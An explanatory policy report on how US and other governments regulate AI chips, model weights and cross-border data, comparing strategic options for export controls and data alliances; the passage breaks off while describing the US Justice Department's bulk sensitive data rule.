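# National strategies for data flows and technology trade, and how they shape AI export controls and alliances

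## Data, chips and models: what governments control and how

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on inputs that move between countries. Maciel (2026), in *Data and Digital Trade Law*, identifies data, processing power and algorithms as the essential ones. Specialised chips provide the processing power, and the algorithms reach users as a trained model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers called model weights. Hospital records can go from France to Virginia over a cable, chips from Taiwan to Malaysia by air, and a model anywhere by download. Governments regulate all of these transfers, but under different bodies of law. Privacy and security statutes cover the records. Export control law covers the chips and, less consistently, the model. Trade agreements limit, at least on paper, how far governments may restrict data flows.

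The separation is hard to maintain in practice. Suppose a company in Malaysia fills a data centre with American-designed chips and trains a model on French hospital records for a customer in China. US export law covers the chips and, since November 2026, can also cover the customer's remote use of them. European data law still applies to the records. Whether the project is lawful depends on agencies in several countries, each applying a different statute.

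### The US licensing sequence

An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without government permission. The main US export controls on commercial goods are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an exporter's duties depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

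Exporters first classify their own items against the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. Exporters may ask BIS for a ruling, but misclassifying an item is no defence if it needed a licence. Items within BIS's jurisdiction that are not on the list fall into a residual category, EAR99, and most EAR99 goods ship without a licence.

Next the exporter checks the destination. Most list entries specify reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The Country Chart is a grid of countries and reasons, and an X where the two meet means that the exporter needs a licence. A few entries, including the one for AI chips, list their own destinations instead of using the chart. BIS can therefore change which countries the chip controls cover without changing the rules for other products.

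The next checks are on the recipient and the use, and either can mean that even EAR99 goods need a licence. For example, an ordinary workstation on no control list still needs one if it is going to a prohibited weapons programme. The best-known check at this stage is the Entity List, a register of foreign companies, institutes and individuals that the US government regards as a threat to its security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to sell a listed party the items specified in its entry. The list is weaker at covering subsidiaries. A September 2025 rule would extend a listing to any foreign firm at least half owned by listed parties, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) put that rule on hold until 10 January 2027.

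An exporter who needs a licence then looks for a licence exception, a standing permission for transactions that meet set conditions. Exceptions seldom remove a licence requirement triggered by the end user or end use. If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a licence, and BIS reviews the application under a stated policy of presumed approval, presumed denial, or case-by-case review with no presumption either way.

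The review policy for licence applications can matter as much as the licence requirement itself. A requirement with a presumption of denial is close to a ban, while the same requirement with case-by-case review leaves room for negotiation. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement for China and Macau but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. The change covered Nvidia's H200, a powerful data-centre chip, along with its equivalents and weaker chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that this could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The smaller figure treats the H200 as available, which is true only to the extent that BIS grants licences.

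### Re-exports and foreign-made goods

A re-export is the shipment of an item under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another. The distinction between exports and re-exports determined who gained from the January 2026 change. The easier review applied to chips exported from the United States after independent laboratory testing there. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that the presumption of denial remained for the same chips shipped from a third country. A Chinese buyer might obtain an H200 shipped from California but had little prospect of obtaining one shipped from Singapore.

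US jurisdiction also extends to goods that have never been in the United States. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out two main routes, one of which depends on content. A foreign-made product comes under the regulations if controlled American parts normally exceed 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few heavily embargoed destinations such as Iran. For certain lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, the permitted share drops to zero when the machine is bound for advanced chip production. This zero limit does not apply if the exporting country controls the same equipment itself. Japan added such machines to its own control list in July 2023 and the Netherlands did so in September 2024, which exempts their exports of those machines from the zero limit.

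The other route is the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, even if they contain no American parts. BIS has written about a dozen versions, and each pairs a test for the product with a test for the destination, the user or the use. The version for advanced computing works as follows:

1. The item must be a chip, computer or component in one of the advanced computing categories, such as 3A090.
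2. It must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant in which a "major component" is itself such a product. A major component means any equipment essential to production, testing equipment included. One essential machine that derives from listed US technology is enough.
3. The maker or shipper must know where the item is going, and any location in the world qualifies.

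An AI chip that a Taiwanese factory makes on such equipment and ships to Germany is therefore under US jurisdiction. The exporter then returns to the licensing sequence to find out whether the chip needs a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), considers it a major development that BIS kept this worldwide reach in November 2026 while repealing much else.

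Other versions of the rule depend on the buyer. BIS added one to the Entity List in August 2020 to target the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* describes how the agency reused that design in 2022 against Chinese organisations it linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction. A footnote beside a company's name on the list triggers these versions. They are broader in that the product need not be an advanced chip, as long as it comes from the specified technology and the footnoted company takes part in the deal.

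### How BIS measures a chip

BIS needed a number to separate AI chips from ordinary ones. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) brought in the first chip controls of this kind, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original test with simpler categories. The measure is total processing performance (TPP), and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

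TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic arithmetic of neural networks. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so the speed on the datasheet is usually 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied, or the larger figure if they differ. If a chip can run at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the resulting values.

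Nvidia advertises about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for the H200. That figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in the data, but BIS counts only dense calculation, which doesn't use the shortcut. The dense figure is half as large, roughly 990, and multiplying it by 16 for the number of bits gives about 15,800.

The main threshold for control is a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of those operations. A chip reaches it at 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The H200 scores more than three times the threshold but well below 21,000, the ceiling that the law firm Pillsbury reports for case-by-case review of sales to China.

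Buyers could get around a limit on TPP alone by linking many small chips. BIS therefore also controls data-centre chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they have at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of the relevant silicon. The formula leaves out memory, although the speed at which a chip can fetch data often limits how fast it runs a model. The same list entry, 3A090, covers high-bandwidth memory in a separate paragraph with its own test.

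Model weights fit this system badly. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, created a classification for the weights of certain advanced closed models, but BIS never enforced the rule and deleted the classification in November 2026. The regulations do not cover published software, and BIS counts unrestricted posting on the internet as publication, so open-weight models, which anyone may download, appear to escape control. The Commerce Department has still used its export powers on individual closed models, as in its June 2026 directive to the developer Anthropic.

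### How data law works

Data law usually lets information move unless a statute stops it. Maciel sorts national approaches by how much they require before data can leave the country.

**Free transfer** means a country does not limit data transfers abroad, often because it has no privacy or security statute. Foreign firms may hesitate to send data to a country without such a law to protect it.

**Transfer with safeguards** takes a private or a public form. In the private form, a company signs standard contractual clauses with the recipient or adopts binding rules for its whole corporate group, and is held responsible afterwards if something goes wrong. In the public form, an authority must give approval before data can be transferred. For example, the European Union examines another country's law and, if it protects personal data well enough, issues an adequacy decision that lets the data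 flow there.

**Localisation** is a legal duty to store or process data inside the country. The mildest laws require a company to keep a local copy of certain data, typically tax or accounting records, but allow it to send the data anywhere. Stricter laws also require local processing and allow transfers abroad only under defined conditions.

**Prohibition** bars the transfer outright or allows it only by individual permission. Governments tend to reserve it for health, biometric and security-related data. Maciel puts Russian and Chinese data laws in this category, along with the American order on bulk sensitive personal data, which the Justice Department now carries out. The American order fits only loosely, since it aims to keep data from named rivals and leaves most other destinations open.

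These grades of restriction overlap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not require local storage, but its conditions for transferring data abroad are so demanding that many technology firms built data centres inside the Union, often in Ireland, where taxes were also low. Local storage also does not guarantee local control. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction wherever it is stored, so even if a government forces an American cloud provider to build data centres in its country, a US court may still be able to order the provider to hand over the data.

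### What a digital trade agreement promises

Governments that sign digital trade agreements, or broader agreements with digital chapters, normally agree to let companies send data across borders for business and not to make local servers a condition of doing business. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a Pacific Rim trade pact, explicitly includes personal information in its commitment on data flows. Maciel reports that of the 477 agreements in a University of Lucerne database in September 2025, only 74 had provisions on data flows and 44 had rules on localisation.

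The exceptions in trade agreements determine how far their commitments on data flows bind governments. Many agreements let a government restrict data flows for a legitimate public policy objective, provided that the measure is no stricter than the objective requires and is not disguised protectionism. A trading partner can challenge whether a measure meets these conditions before a panel. Governments have usually lost when defending restrictions under the similar general exceptions of the World Trade Organization (WTO).

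Most agreements model their security exceptions on WTO texts. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), an Asia-Pacific agreement that includes China and Japan, goes further. Its data rules include a self-judging exception, which lets the government that invokes it decide for itself whether its security requires the restriction. RCEP therefore gives companies some protection against a poorly designed privacy law but very little against restrictions that officials justify on security grounds. Officials now treat much more data as a security matter than they used to, including commercial and consumer data.

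### Who decides

In the United States, BIS handles export licences, the US Trade Representative negotiates trade agreements, and the Justice Department runs the restrictions on bulk personal data. The State Department controls arms exports, and the Treasury administers sanctions. In the European Union, the Commission negotiates trade agreements and issues adequacy decisions, but member states grant export licences, which is why the Dutch government, rather than the Commission, added lithography machines to its control list. China's commerce ministry handles both export controls and trade talks, while the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews transfers of important data abroad. Because one ministry covers chips, minerals and tariffs, Beijing can probably exchange concessions on one for concessions on another more easily.

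Divided responsibility matters most to partners, the countries a government wants inside its technology system. A partner can negotiate open data flows with the US Trade Representative and then face a chip restriction from BIS, which took no part in those talks. The agency that issues a rule may also not have written it. When BIS (2026) announced its November rule on remote access to chips, it said the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. A foreign minister or chip company that had spent the year lobbying BIS may have been talking to the wrong people.

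The same rule requires licences for chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, and lets the Commerce Secretary add more. Under the Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the Commerce Secretary must consult either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. A country can therefore be added without consulting the State Department, which has to manage the relationship with that country afterwards.

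### Chronology, 2018 to November 2026

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | EU General Data Protection Regulation |
| August 2018 | US Export Control Reform Act |
| December 2018 | CPTPP |
| August 2020 | Entity List foreign direct product rule |
| December 2020 | China's Export Control Law |
| September 2021 | China's Data Security Law |
| January 2022 | RCEP |
| February 2022 | Russia and Belarus foreign direct product rules |
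| October 2022 | First US controls on advanced AI chips |
| October 2023 | Revised US chip controls |
| February 2024 | African Continental Free Trade Area Digital Trade Protocol |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule |
| April 2025 | US Justice Department data security rule |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule |
| November 2025 | Suspension of the Affiliates Rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China |
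| June 2026 | Commerce Department directive on Anthropic's models |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule; formal rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule |

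## Policy options and what each assumes about allies and rivals

Governments can use the same legal powers for different ends. A licence requirement can keep chips away from China, or it can give Washington something to trade for better access to another country's market. The right use depends on what officials believe about rivals, whose AI gains they treat as a threat, and about the partners they want on their side. American writers have mostly debated data and AI technology separately, although both debates depend on the same few beliefs.

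### Four models for data

By mid-2023 the Biden administration and Congress had produced many proposals to limit China's access to Americans' data, from bans on Chinese apps to export controls on personal records. *A Framework for Assessing U.S. Data Policy Toward China* (Sacks and Swire, 2023) sorts them into four models and compares their effects on trade, national security and privacy. It doesn't pick a best model, but it clearly describes the drawbacks of each.

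Officials worried about several kinds of harm, including harm to particular people. Chinese security services could combine location data from a broker with records they had already stolen, then blackmail someone with a security clearance or track a dissident abroad. In 2019 the US committee that reviews foreign investment ordered a Chinese gaming company to sell the gay dating app Grindr. One worry was that Beijing could match Grindr's records with more than 21 million personnel files it had presumably obtained in the breach of the Office of Personnel Management.

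Other harms come from data about whole populations, which could help Chinese companies build AI products for foreign markets or make propaganda more persuasive. All these harms are harder to judge because a buyer can store a harmless-looking dataset and combine it with another years later.

**Digital free trade** aims at economic growth. It would not limit data going to China merely because China has an authoritarian government, and Sacks and Swire considered it largely the status quo in the United States. Its main tool is a trade agreement that protects data flows, such as the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, and anyone who wants a restriction must show a risk that fits one of the agreement's exceptions. A tougher variant uses restrictions as leverage. If China makes foreign cloud firms store data locally, the United States does the same to Chinese firms until both sides relent.

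Supporters of this model assume that trade restrains a rival by giving it more to lose from an attack, and they see no need to treat allies differently from anyone else. They concede that the model leaves data exposed. Chinese authorities routinely get access to data that companies hold in China, and the country lacks legal safeguards against excessive surveillance.

**Blocking adversaries** means stopping data from reaching named governments to remove security harms. Its tools include investment reviews, a Commerce Department power to block technology transactions, and a bill from Senator Ron Wyden that would put some personal data under export control. The Justice Department's 2025 rule on bulk sensitive data has since made part of this approach law. The premise of the approach is that a rival government can obtain any data its companies hold, so a company's nationality is a fair guide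 to risk.

Sacks and Swire list several drawbacks of this approach. China's personal information law lets Beijing retaliate in kind against discriminatory measures, which could stop American banks and cloud providers from handling Chinese citizens' data anywhere in the world. Allies may also use the same approach against the United States. After Washington moved against TikTok, France considered banning data exports by WhatsApp and Instagram. Limits on technical data could make American cybersecurity companies less useful to foreign customers. The approach also doesn't address privacy abuses by American companies.

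**Privacy law** would put every company under the same strict rules, whatever its nationality. The United States came closest with a 2022 bill that passed a House committee 53 to 2 but never became law. It would have allowed transfers abroad by default, while making companies disclose any flows to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. European law restricts such transfers by default. This option assumes that harm begins when companies collect and sell data, so a rival is only one of many possible abusers and an ally with weak laws is also a risk. Strict rules can therefore reduce trade even between allies. They can also miss an intelligence threat, because they protect data in general without assessing who might want it. Sacks and Swire still come closest to a recommendation here, saying that a privacy statute with a few targeted transfer limits is worth considering.

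The **data allies** model would let data move easily within a coalition and apply stricter rules to outsiders. It uses a list of approved countries, rather than the list of forbidden countries used to block adversaries. Its tools include Data Free Flow with Trust, an initiative Japan launched in 2019, and the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), under which auditors certify companies' handling of data. Members need not all be democracies, and Sacks and Swire mention Singapore as a likely member.

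The data allies model depends on partners trusting one another's security agencies, which has been difficult even for the US and Europe. Europe's top court struck down an earlier EU-US data agreement and could strike down its successor. Members must also decide who qualifies. Sacks and Swire point out that if members impose broad and strict limits on everyone else, the model becomes effectively the same as blocking adversaries.

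### Who wants a data alliance, and on what terms

Cory and Sinha (2025) make the fullest recent case for an alliance in *The Case for U.S. Leadership on Global Data Governance*. Both work for a consultancy that advises on cross-border data. They argue that the Trump administration wants the world to use American AI but has no data strategy to support that goal. American technology companies tend to serve many countries from centralised systems, so laws requiring local data storage hurt them more than they hurt local competitors. The number of such laws in force rose from 67 in 2017 to 144 in 2021.

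Cory and Sinha think Japan, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom will keep advocating open data flows but lack the influence to set global norms without Washington. They propose bringing the United Kingdom, India and Indonesia into the CBPR system. They also want a "trusted cloud" initiative, in which partners agree on the audits and technical controls that make a provider trustworthy. Buyers in emerging markets now choose cloud services mainly on price, where Chinese firms are strong, and a common standard would let them compare trustworthiness as well. Cory and Sinha assume that no Chinese company could realistically refuse a demand from the security services. They also assume that if Washington keeps its technology closed, allies will restrict American firms and build their own.

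Robert Atkinson's *A U.S. Grand Strategy for the Global Digital Economy*, which the think tank ITIF published as the Biden administration took shape, relies less on shared values. Atkinson wants to limit China's digital progress and trade freely with like-minded countries, and he is willing to threaten allies. If the EU blocked data flows to the United States, he would cut intelligence sharing and stop European firms from moving Americans' data to Europe. He expects alliances to shift from issue to issue. Even so, he proposes a trade body whose members would defend one another against Chinese economic pressure. He also warns against unilateral export controls on products that China can mostly buy elsewhere, since such controls need allies' participation to work.

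A third proposal treats data as raw material for AI. In rebuilding.tech's *Securing Access to Foreign Data Flows for AI*, Tim Hwang and Josh Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation argue that leading developers have already used most public web data and now need proprietary records from factories, hospitals and telecoms networks. They want US trade negotiators to obtain those records from allies, exclusively where possible, so that rivals cannot train on them. The deals could include exceptions to local privacy and intellectual property rules. No government has tried this. A partner would have to weaken protections for its own citizens and forgo other buyers in return for a promise of faster AI development on both sides.

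### Three routes to technology leadership

People disagree about policy on chips and models partly because they picture different contests. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes four kinds. A simple race has a finish line and one winner. An arms race rewards secrecy and denial, so denying technology to the rival makes most sense there. An innovation race has many rounds and many winners, which favors open markets. Adoption decides a platform race, which favors spreading one's own technology.

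David Feith of the Hudson Institute makes the case for denying China advanced chips in *AI and the American Dream* (2026), his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. He argues that advanced AI depends on scale, that scale requires computing power, and that China has too little of it. He cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He answers the objection that controls push China to build its own chips by arguing that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls. In his view, Beijing would pursue self-reliance anyway, and selling it chips would only help it do so.

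Feith's testimony treats allies partly as a problem, because Dutch and Japanese firms still sell China chipmaking equipment. He supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would press their governments to align with US controls and, if that failed, use US jurisdiction over foreign-made goods. He also cites a median estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of its total computing power. Feith uses this estimate to argue for tighter enforcement, but a sceptic could see it as evidence that denying China chips is unworkable.

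Those who want to outpace China through open markets reject the idea that the competition has an end point. Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who holds that national power comes from using a technology throughout the economy, regardless of who invents it. On this view, export controls give up foreign sales that pay for research and encourage customers to find other suppliers. Political scientists use the term "weaponised interdependence" when a state exploits other countries' reliance on a network it controls, and each use gives those countries a reason to leave the network.

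The best-known advocate of this position is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which would gain from it, as the Internet Governance Project admits. The group also cites Federal Reserve economists' estimate that export controls cost affected American companies $158 billion in market value, against $18 billion for their Chinese targets. That comparison leaves out any security benefit, which is the purpose of the controls. The group argues that a lead of six or nine months would be unlikely to decide a war. It may be right about conventional fighting, but a few months could matter considerably in cyber operations.

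Several other writers doubt that controls can work. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues only that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* calls for wider foreign access to American models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) also think export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading, but they want better regulation at home, so opponents of export controls don't always oppose domestic regulation.

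The third option is to spread a country's own technology until others depend on it. CNAS (2025) describes this as the Trump administration's main departure from the Biden approach, whose worldwide chip rules had provoked a backlash from allies. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, summarized the idea as "Winning the AI race = market share." The administration's AI Action Plan offers chips, models, applications and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" (MeriTalk, 2025).

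The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* explains why dependence might last. AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software, and popular free tools run on top of it, so switching to another company's chips means redoing work. The institute also cites the European GSM standard for mobile phones. Its American competitor was technically better, but more companies had built on GSM, so it passed 90 per cent of the market by 2014. China could benefit in the same way, since Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, made Chinese AI models the default on its phones in 2025.

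AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) disputes the assumption that buyers of American chips will also adopt the rest of America's AI technology. Nvidia chips can run any developer's models, whereas Huawei's 5G equipment needs Huawei's software. Of 103 models that Chinese developers created in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the order behind the export programme, has himself warned that data centres built with American subsidies could end up running Chinese models. The article favours renting out access to the chips, so that American cloud companies keep them, check their customers and earn a continuing income. Its criticism is persuasive about models but less damaging to the claim about hardware, since it also says that Nvidia's CUDA software makes training on Chinese chips comparatively slow and expensive.

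### Objections from China and from developing countries

In *The Folly of Restricting Cross-Border Data Flows* (2025), Zhang Monan of the Chinese think tank CCIEE objects that Washington presumes China is a risk, so Chinese developers must prove themselves trustworthy before anyone has shown that they misused data. Zhang argues that "trusted" alliances among the United States, Europe and Japan would split AI into blocs, and a company would have to redesign the same product for each. Zhang would start with limited exchanges on subjects such as deepfakes and automated driving.

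This is a fair description of blocking adversaries, which uses nationality as a stand-in for conduct. It is a weaker defence of openness, because Zhang discusses American and European restrictions but not China's, and Cory and Sinha rank China first in the world for data localisation. Zhang also warns that Chinese models would suffer badly without foreign medical images and academic literature, which would encourage Americans who want to withhold such data.

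In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, the trade scholar Susan Aaronson (2025) takes third countries into account. The economist Joan Robinson used "beggar-thy-neighbour" in the 1930s for policies that benefit one nation at the expense of the rest. Aaronson finds that the United States has gone further than any other country in denying a competitor all three of chips, data and capital. She adds that Washington supplies Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are also authoritarian, and that this inconsistency weakens trust in its stated reasons for the restrictions.

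The criticism that denial slows China has little force with supporters of denial, since that is their aim. It has more force when applied to developing countries, which nobody is targeting. They need AI to keep their exports competitive but must buy it from countries that heavily subsidise their own AI industries. Aaronson also compares data controls to a game of whack-a-mole, because a rival can combine data it buys, gathers and steals. She proposes purpose limitation instead, which forbids companies to sell data for any purpose they did not define when collecting it.

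### Four assumptions that decide the choice

Much of this disagreement depends on four assumptions. One is whether the rival can find substitutes for what a government withholds. Feith thinks China cannot replace the best chips, while the Internet Governance Project thinks controls speed up the search for substitutes. The time this takes matters as much as the outcome, since a five-year delay could be worth having even if China eventually succeeded. The answer may also differ between data and chips. Aaronson's point about theft and brokers applies well to consumer records, but less well to a steelmaker's private production logs.

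The effect of an export control also depends on whether partners adopt similar ones. If Japanese or Dutch firms sell what American firms may not, a unilateral control mostly moves revenue abroad. Cory and Sinha would offer partners benefits to align, and Atkinson would also apply pressure. A data rule needs less foreign help where American companies hold the records, because Washington can regulate those companies directly.

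The choice also depends on whether the harm comes from specific data or from general AI capability. A spy can exploit a stolen personnel file on an ordinary computer, so a government worried about blackmail can restrict a short list of sensitive records without restricting chips. A government worried about AI capability can't draw up such a short list, because almost any large dataset could improve some model, and so could more chips or a copied set of model weights. Sacks and Swire found both worries in the same American proposals, which helps explain why the proper scope of the restrictions was so hard to define.

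Finally, supporters of exports assume that dependence on a supplier lasts. CUDA is good evidence that it can. But dependence declines when the supplier exploits it, so a government that plans to use it as leverage should expect that leverage to weaken.

Each row of the table shows a set of answers and the option it favours. A dash means that the answer makes little difference.

| Can the rival find substitutes? | Will partners align? | Where does the harm come from? | Does dependence last? | Preferred option |
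|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | General AI capability | – | Deny the rival |
| Yes | No | General AI capability | No | Outpace through open markets |
| Yes, and it can sell them to partners | Yes, for a good enough offer | General AI capability | Yes | Spread one's own technology |
| No | No | Specific data | – | Blocking adversaries |
| No | Yes | Specific data | – | Data allies |
| Yes, through theft or data brokers | – | Specific data | – | Privacy law |
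| – | – | Neither is serious enough for general limits | – | Digital free trade |

The options above leave out a difficult case, in which the rival has no substitutes, partners will not align their controls, and the controlling country fears the rival's general AI capability. Denial can still work there, but only while the controlling country holds a chokepoint where its partners' firms cannot replace the supply or where its own law applies to foreign suppliers.

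### One cloud operator under each option

Suppose a cloud company in a partner country wants 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. It stores health records for an American insurer, and a Chinese app developer rents computing time in the same data centre. Sacks and Swire wrote only about data, so applying their models to the chips extends their reasoning.

Under digital free trade, the company buys the chips, keeps the records and serves the Chinese developer. A government could intervene only if it showed a specific risk, for example with evidence that the developer had tried to access the records. Under the tougher version, the United States might bar the developer until China opened its cloud market.

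Under a policy of blocking adversaries, the operator can hold the records because it is not from a rival country, but the developer must have no way to access them. A cautious regulator might make the operator choose between the two customers. If officials applied the same logic to the chips, they would allow the sale but forbid the developer to use the chips.

A privacy law would produce a different result. It would not cover the chip sale, and the developer, whatever its nationality, could go on renting chips to process its own lawfully collected data. The insurer, however, would have to bind the operator to strict terms, and no customer, whether Chinese, American or local, could use the health records for an unrelated purpose. Under a European-style default, the insurer might not be allowed to send the records to the operator at all if the operator's country had weak protections, even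 if that country was a treaty ally.

If the partner country qualifies as a data ally, the records can move there without case-by-case permission, and the operator might seek certification as a trusted cloud. The Chinese developer could stay if the certification required only strict separation. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in 2025 that allies could buy AI chips if approved American operators ran the data centre and the cloud. A local company would not meet that condition, although Cory and Sinha suggest that the idea could extend to trusted providers from allied countries.

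A government set on denial would approve the chips only if the operator excluded the developer. Isolating the health records would not help, because the harm comes from the computing power itself. Feith argues that when a Chinese company rents a chip in Southeast Asia, China gets most of the strategic benefit even though the chip stays outside the country. When he testified in June 2026, the Trump administration had dropped a Biden-era limit on such rentals without replacing it. The interim rule BIS issued in November 2026, which Morrison Foerster describes as targeting remote access, can now cover these rentals.

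Supporters of open markets would sell the chips and welcome the developer's business, because the rent it pays helps the operator buy more American hardware. They would let ordinary privacy law govern the health records.

A government trying to spread its technology would also approve the sale, and might finance it, but would want the operator to offer American models and software too. The America First Policy Institute would add security conditions, perhaps including a way to verify each chip's location, and would bar Chinese firms from benefiting. AI Frontiers would rather have the operator rent capacity on chips in the United States. The American provider could then check the users and cut off the developer, but the partner country would not get the data centre it wanted.

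### Where the options conflict

The most obvious conflict is between free data flow and blocking. Cory and Sinha describe an administration that pressed Indonesia to commit to letting personal data move to the United States while enforcing a rule at home that many practitioners compare to export control for data. Other governments can cite that rule when they write their own. The two policies are compatible if the restrictions stay narrow, since trade agreements have always had security exceptions. Sacks and Swire warn that widespread bans based on nationality could make restrictions the norm.

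Exclusive training-data deals conflict with several options. They restrict a partner's freedom to share data with anyone else, which is hard to reconcile with free trade. The rebuilding.tech proposal also raises the possibility of exceptions to partners' privacy laws, but the kind of alliance Cory and Sinha want depends on partners believing that Americans will respect those laws.

Denial and export promotion can support each other, but their advocates often describe China in incompatible ways. They justify denial by saying that China cannot make enough good chips, and urgent exports by saying that partners will buy Chinese technology if the United States delays. AI Frontiers raises this objection about hardware, since Huawei was not exporting AI chips in 2025 and could not meet demand at home. The claims are easier to reconcile if the first is about chips and the second is about models,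 because China can offer partners capable models today even if it has few chips to spare. That would justify promoting American models and cloud services abroad more than it would justify rushing chip exports.

Pressuring partners to match American export controls may also work at first but later persuade them to buy from other suppliers. According to Davis Polk's *America's AI Action Plan Pillar 3*, the plan would use the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs where partners diverge from those controls. Yet Cory and Sinha report that European allies already fear an arbitrary loss of chips and digital services. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models must have added to that fear, since Graylin and Rosenwasser describe it as covering all foreign nationals.

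Feith proposes competing hard at home, exporting to allies and trusted partners, and denying China access. This approach is coherent as long as officials can keep the two groups of customers apart, so it depends heavily on companies like the cloud operator. Selling China less advanced chips, as Washington agreed to do with the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 that December, makes sense only if the chips are good enough to stop Chinese buyers from switching to Huawei but too weak to help them catch up. The H200 may not meet either condition. Feith calls it far beyond anything China can produce at scale, and China had received none by April 2026, possibly because some officials in Beijing wanted Chinese labs to rely on Huawei.

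## Restrictions on data leaving a country

Until 2024, American law let companies sell most personal data to almost any foreign buyer. That February, President Biden ordered the Justice Department to keep sensitive personal data from rival governments, and in April Congress banned data brokers from selling it to them. China and the European Union already restricted data exports, but neither based its restrictions mainly on a list of rivals.

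### The US data security rule

The Justice Department's rule, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect on 8 April 2025, and its audit and reporting duties followed on 6 October. The law firm White & Case (2026) warns companies not to treat the rule as a future problem, because it now applies in full. The rule covers a deal if it gives a country of concern, or someone tied to one, access to enough sensitive data through one of four kinds of contract (eCFR, *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, 2025).

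The Attorney General, with the agreement of the Secretaries of State and Commerce, has named six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

A "covered person" is usually a foreign company or individual tied to one of these countries. A foreign company qualifies if it has its legal seat or main place of business there, or if countries of concern and other covered persons together own at least half of it. Indirect ownership counts too, so if a Shanghai resident owns half of a Dutch firm that owns all of a Brazilian one, the rule covers both firms. The rule also covers the foreign employees and contractors of covered companies, and any foreigner who lives mainly in a country of concern. The Attorney General can designate others by name, including Americans.

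Nationality alone doesn't make someone a covered person. A Chinese citizen living in Ohio is a US person under the rule, and a Russian citizen living in Germany is not a covered person unless they work for a covered company or government. The American subsidiary of a Chinese company is normally a US person too. It can hold Americans' data but can't sell that data to its parent company.

The next test is the kind and amount of data.

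| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Related biological data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face or voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

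Companies must add up the data they have made available to the same foreign party over 12 months, so splitting a sale into small batches doesn't keep it under the threshold. If a dataset mixes categories, the lowest threshold applies. Removing names or encrypting the records doesn't exempt them, because a buyer might identify people by combining the records with other data.

According to the Department of Justice's compliance guide, *Data Security Program* (2025), the rule covers any amount of precise location data from listed sensitive sites. It also covers any amount of sensitive data that a seller markets as linked to government staff, including people who left within the past two years.

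The type of contract then determines what the parties may do. The rule prohibits data brokerage with covered persons, which means selling or licensing data to someone who did not collect it from the people it describes. Even an app developer who knowingly installs an advertising tracker that sends users' data to a covered person may be a data broker under the rule. The rule also prohibits giving covered persons bulk genomic and related data, or biological samples from which they could derive it, under any of the four kinds of contract.

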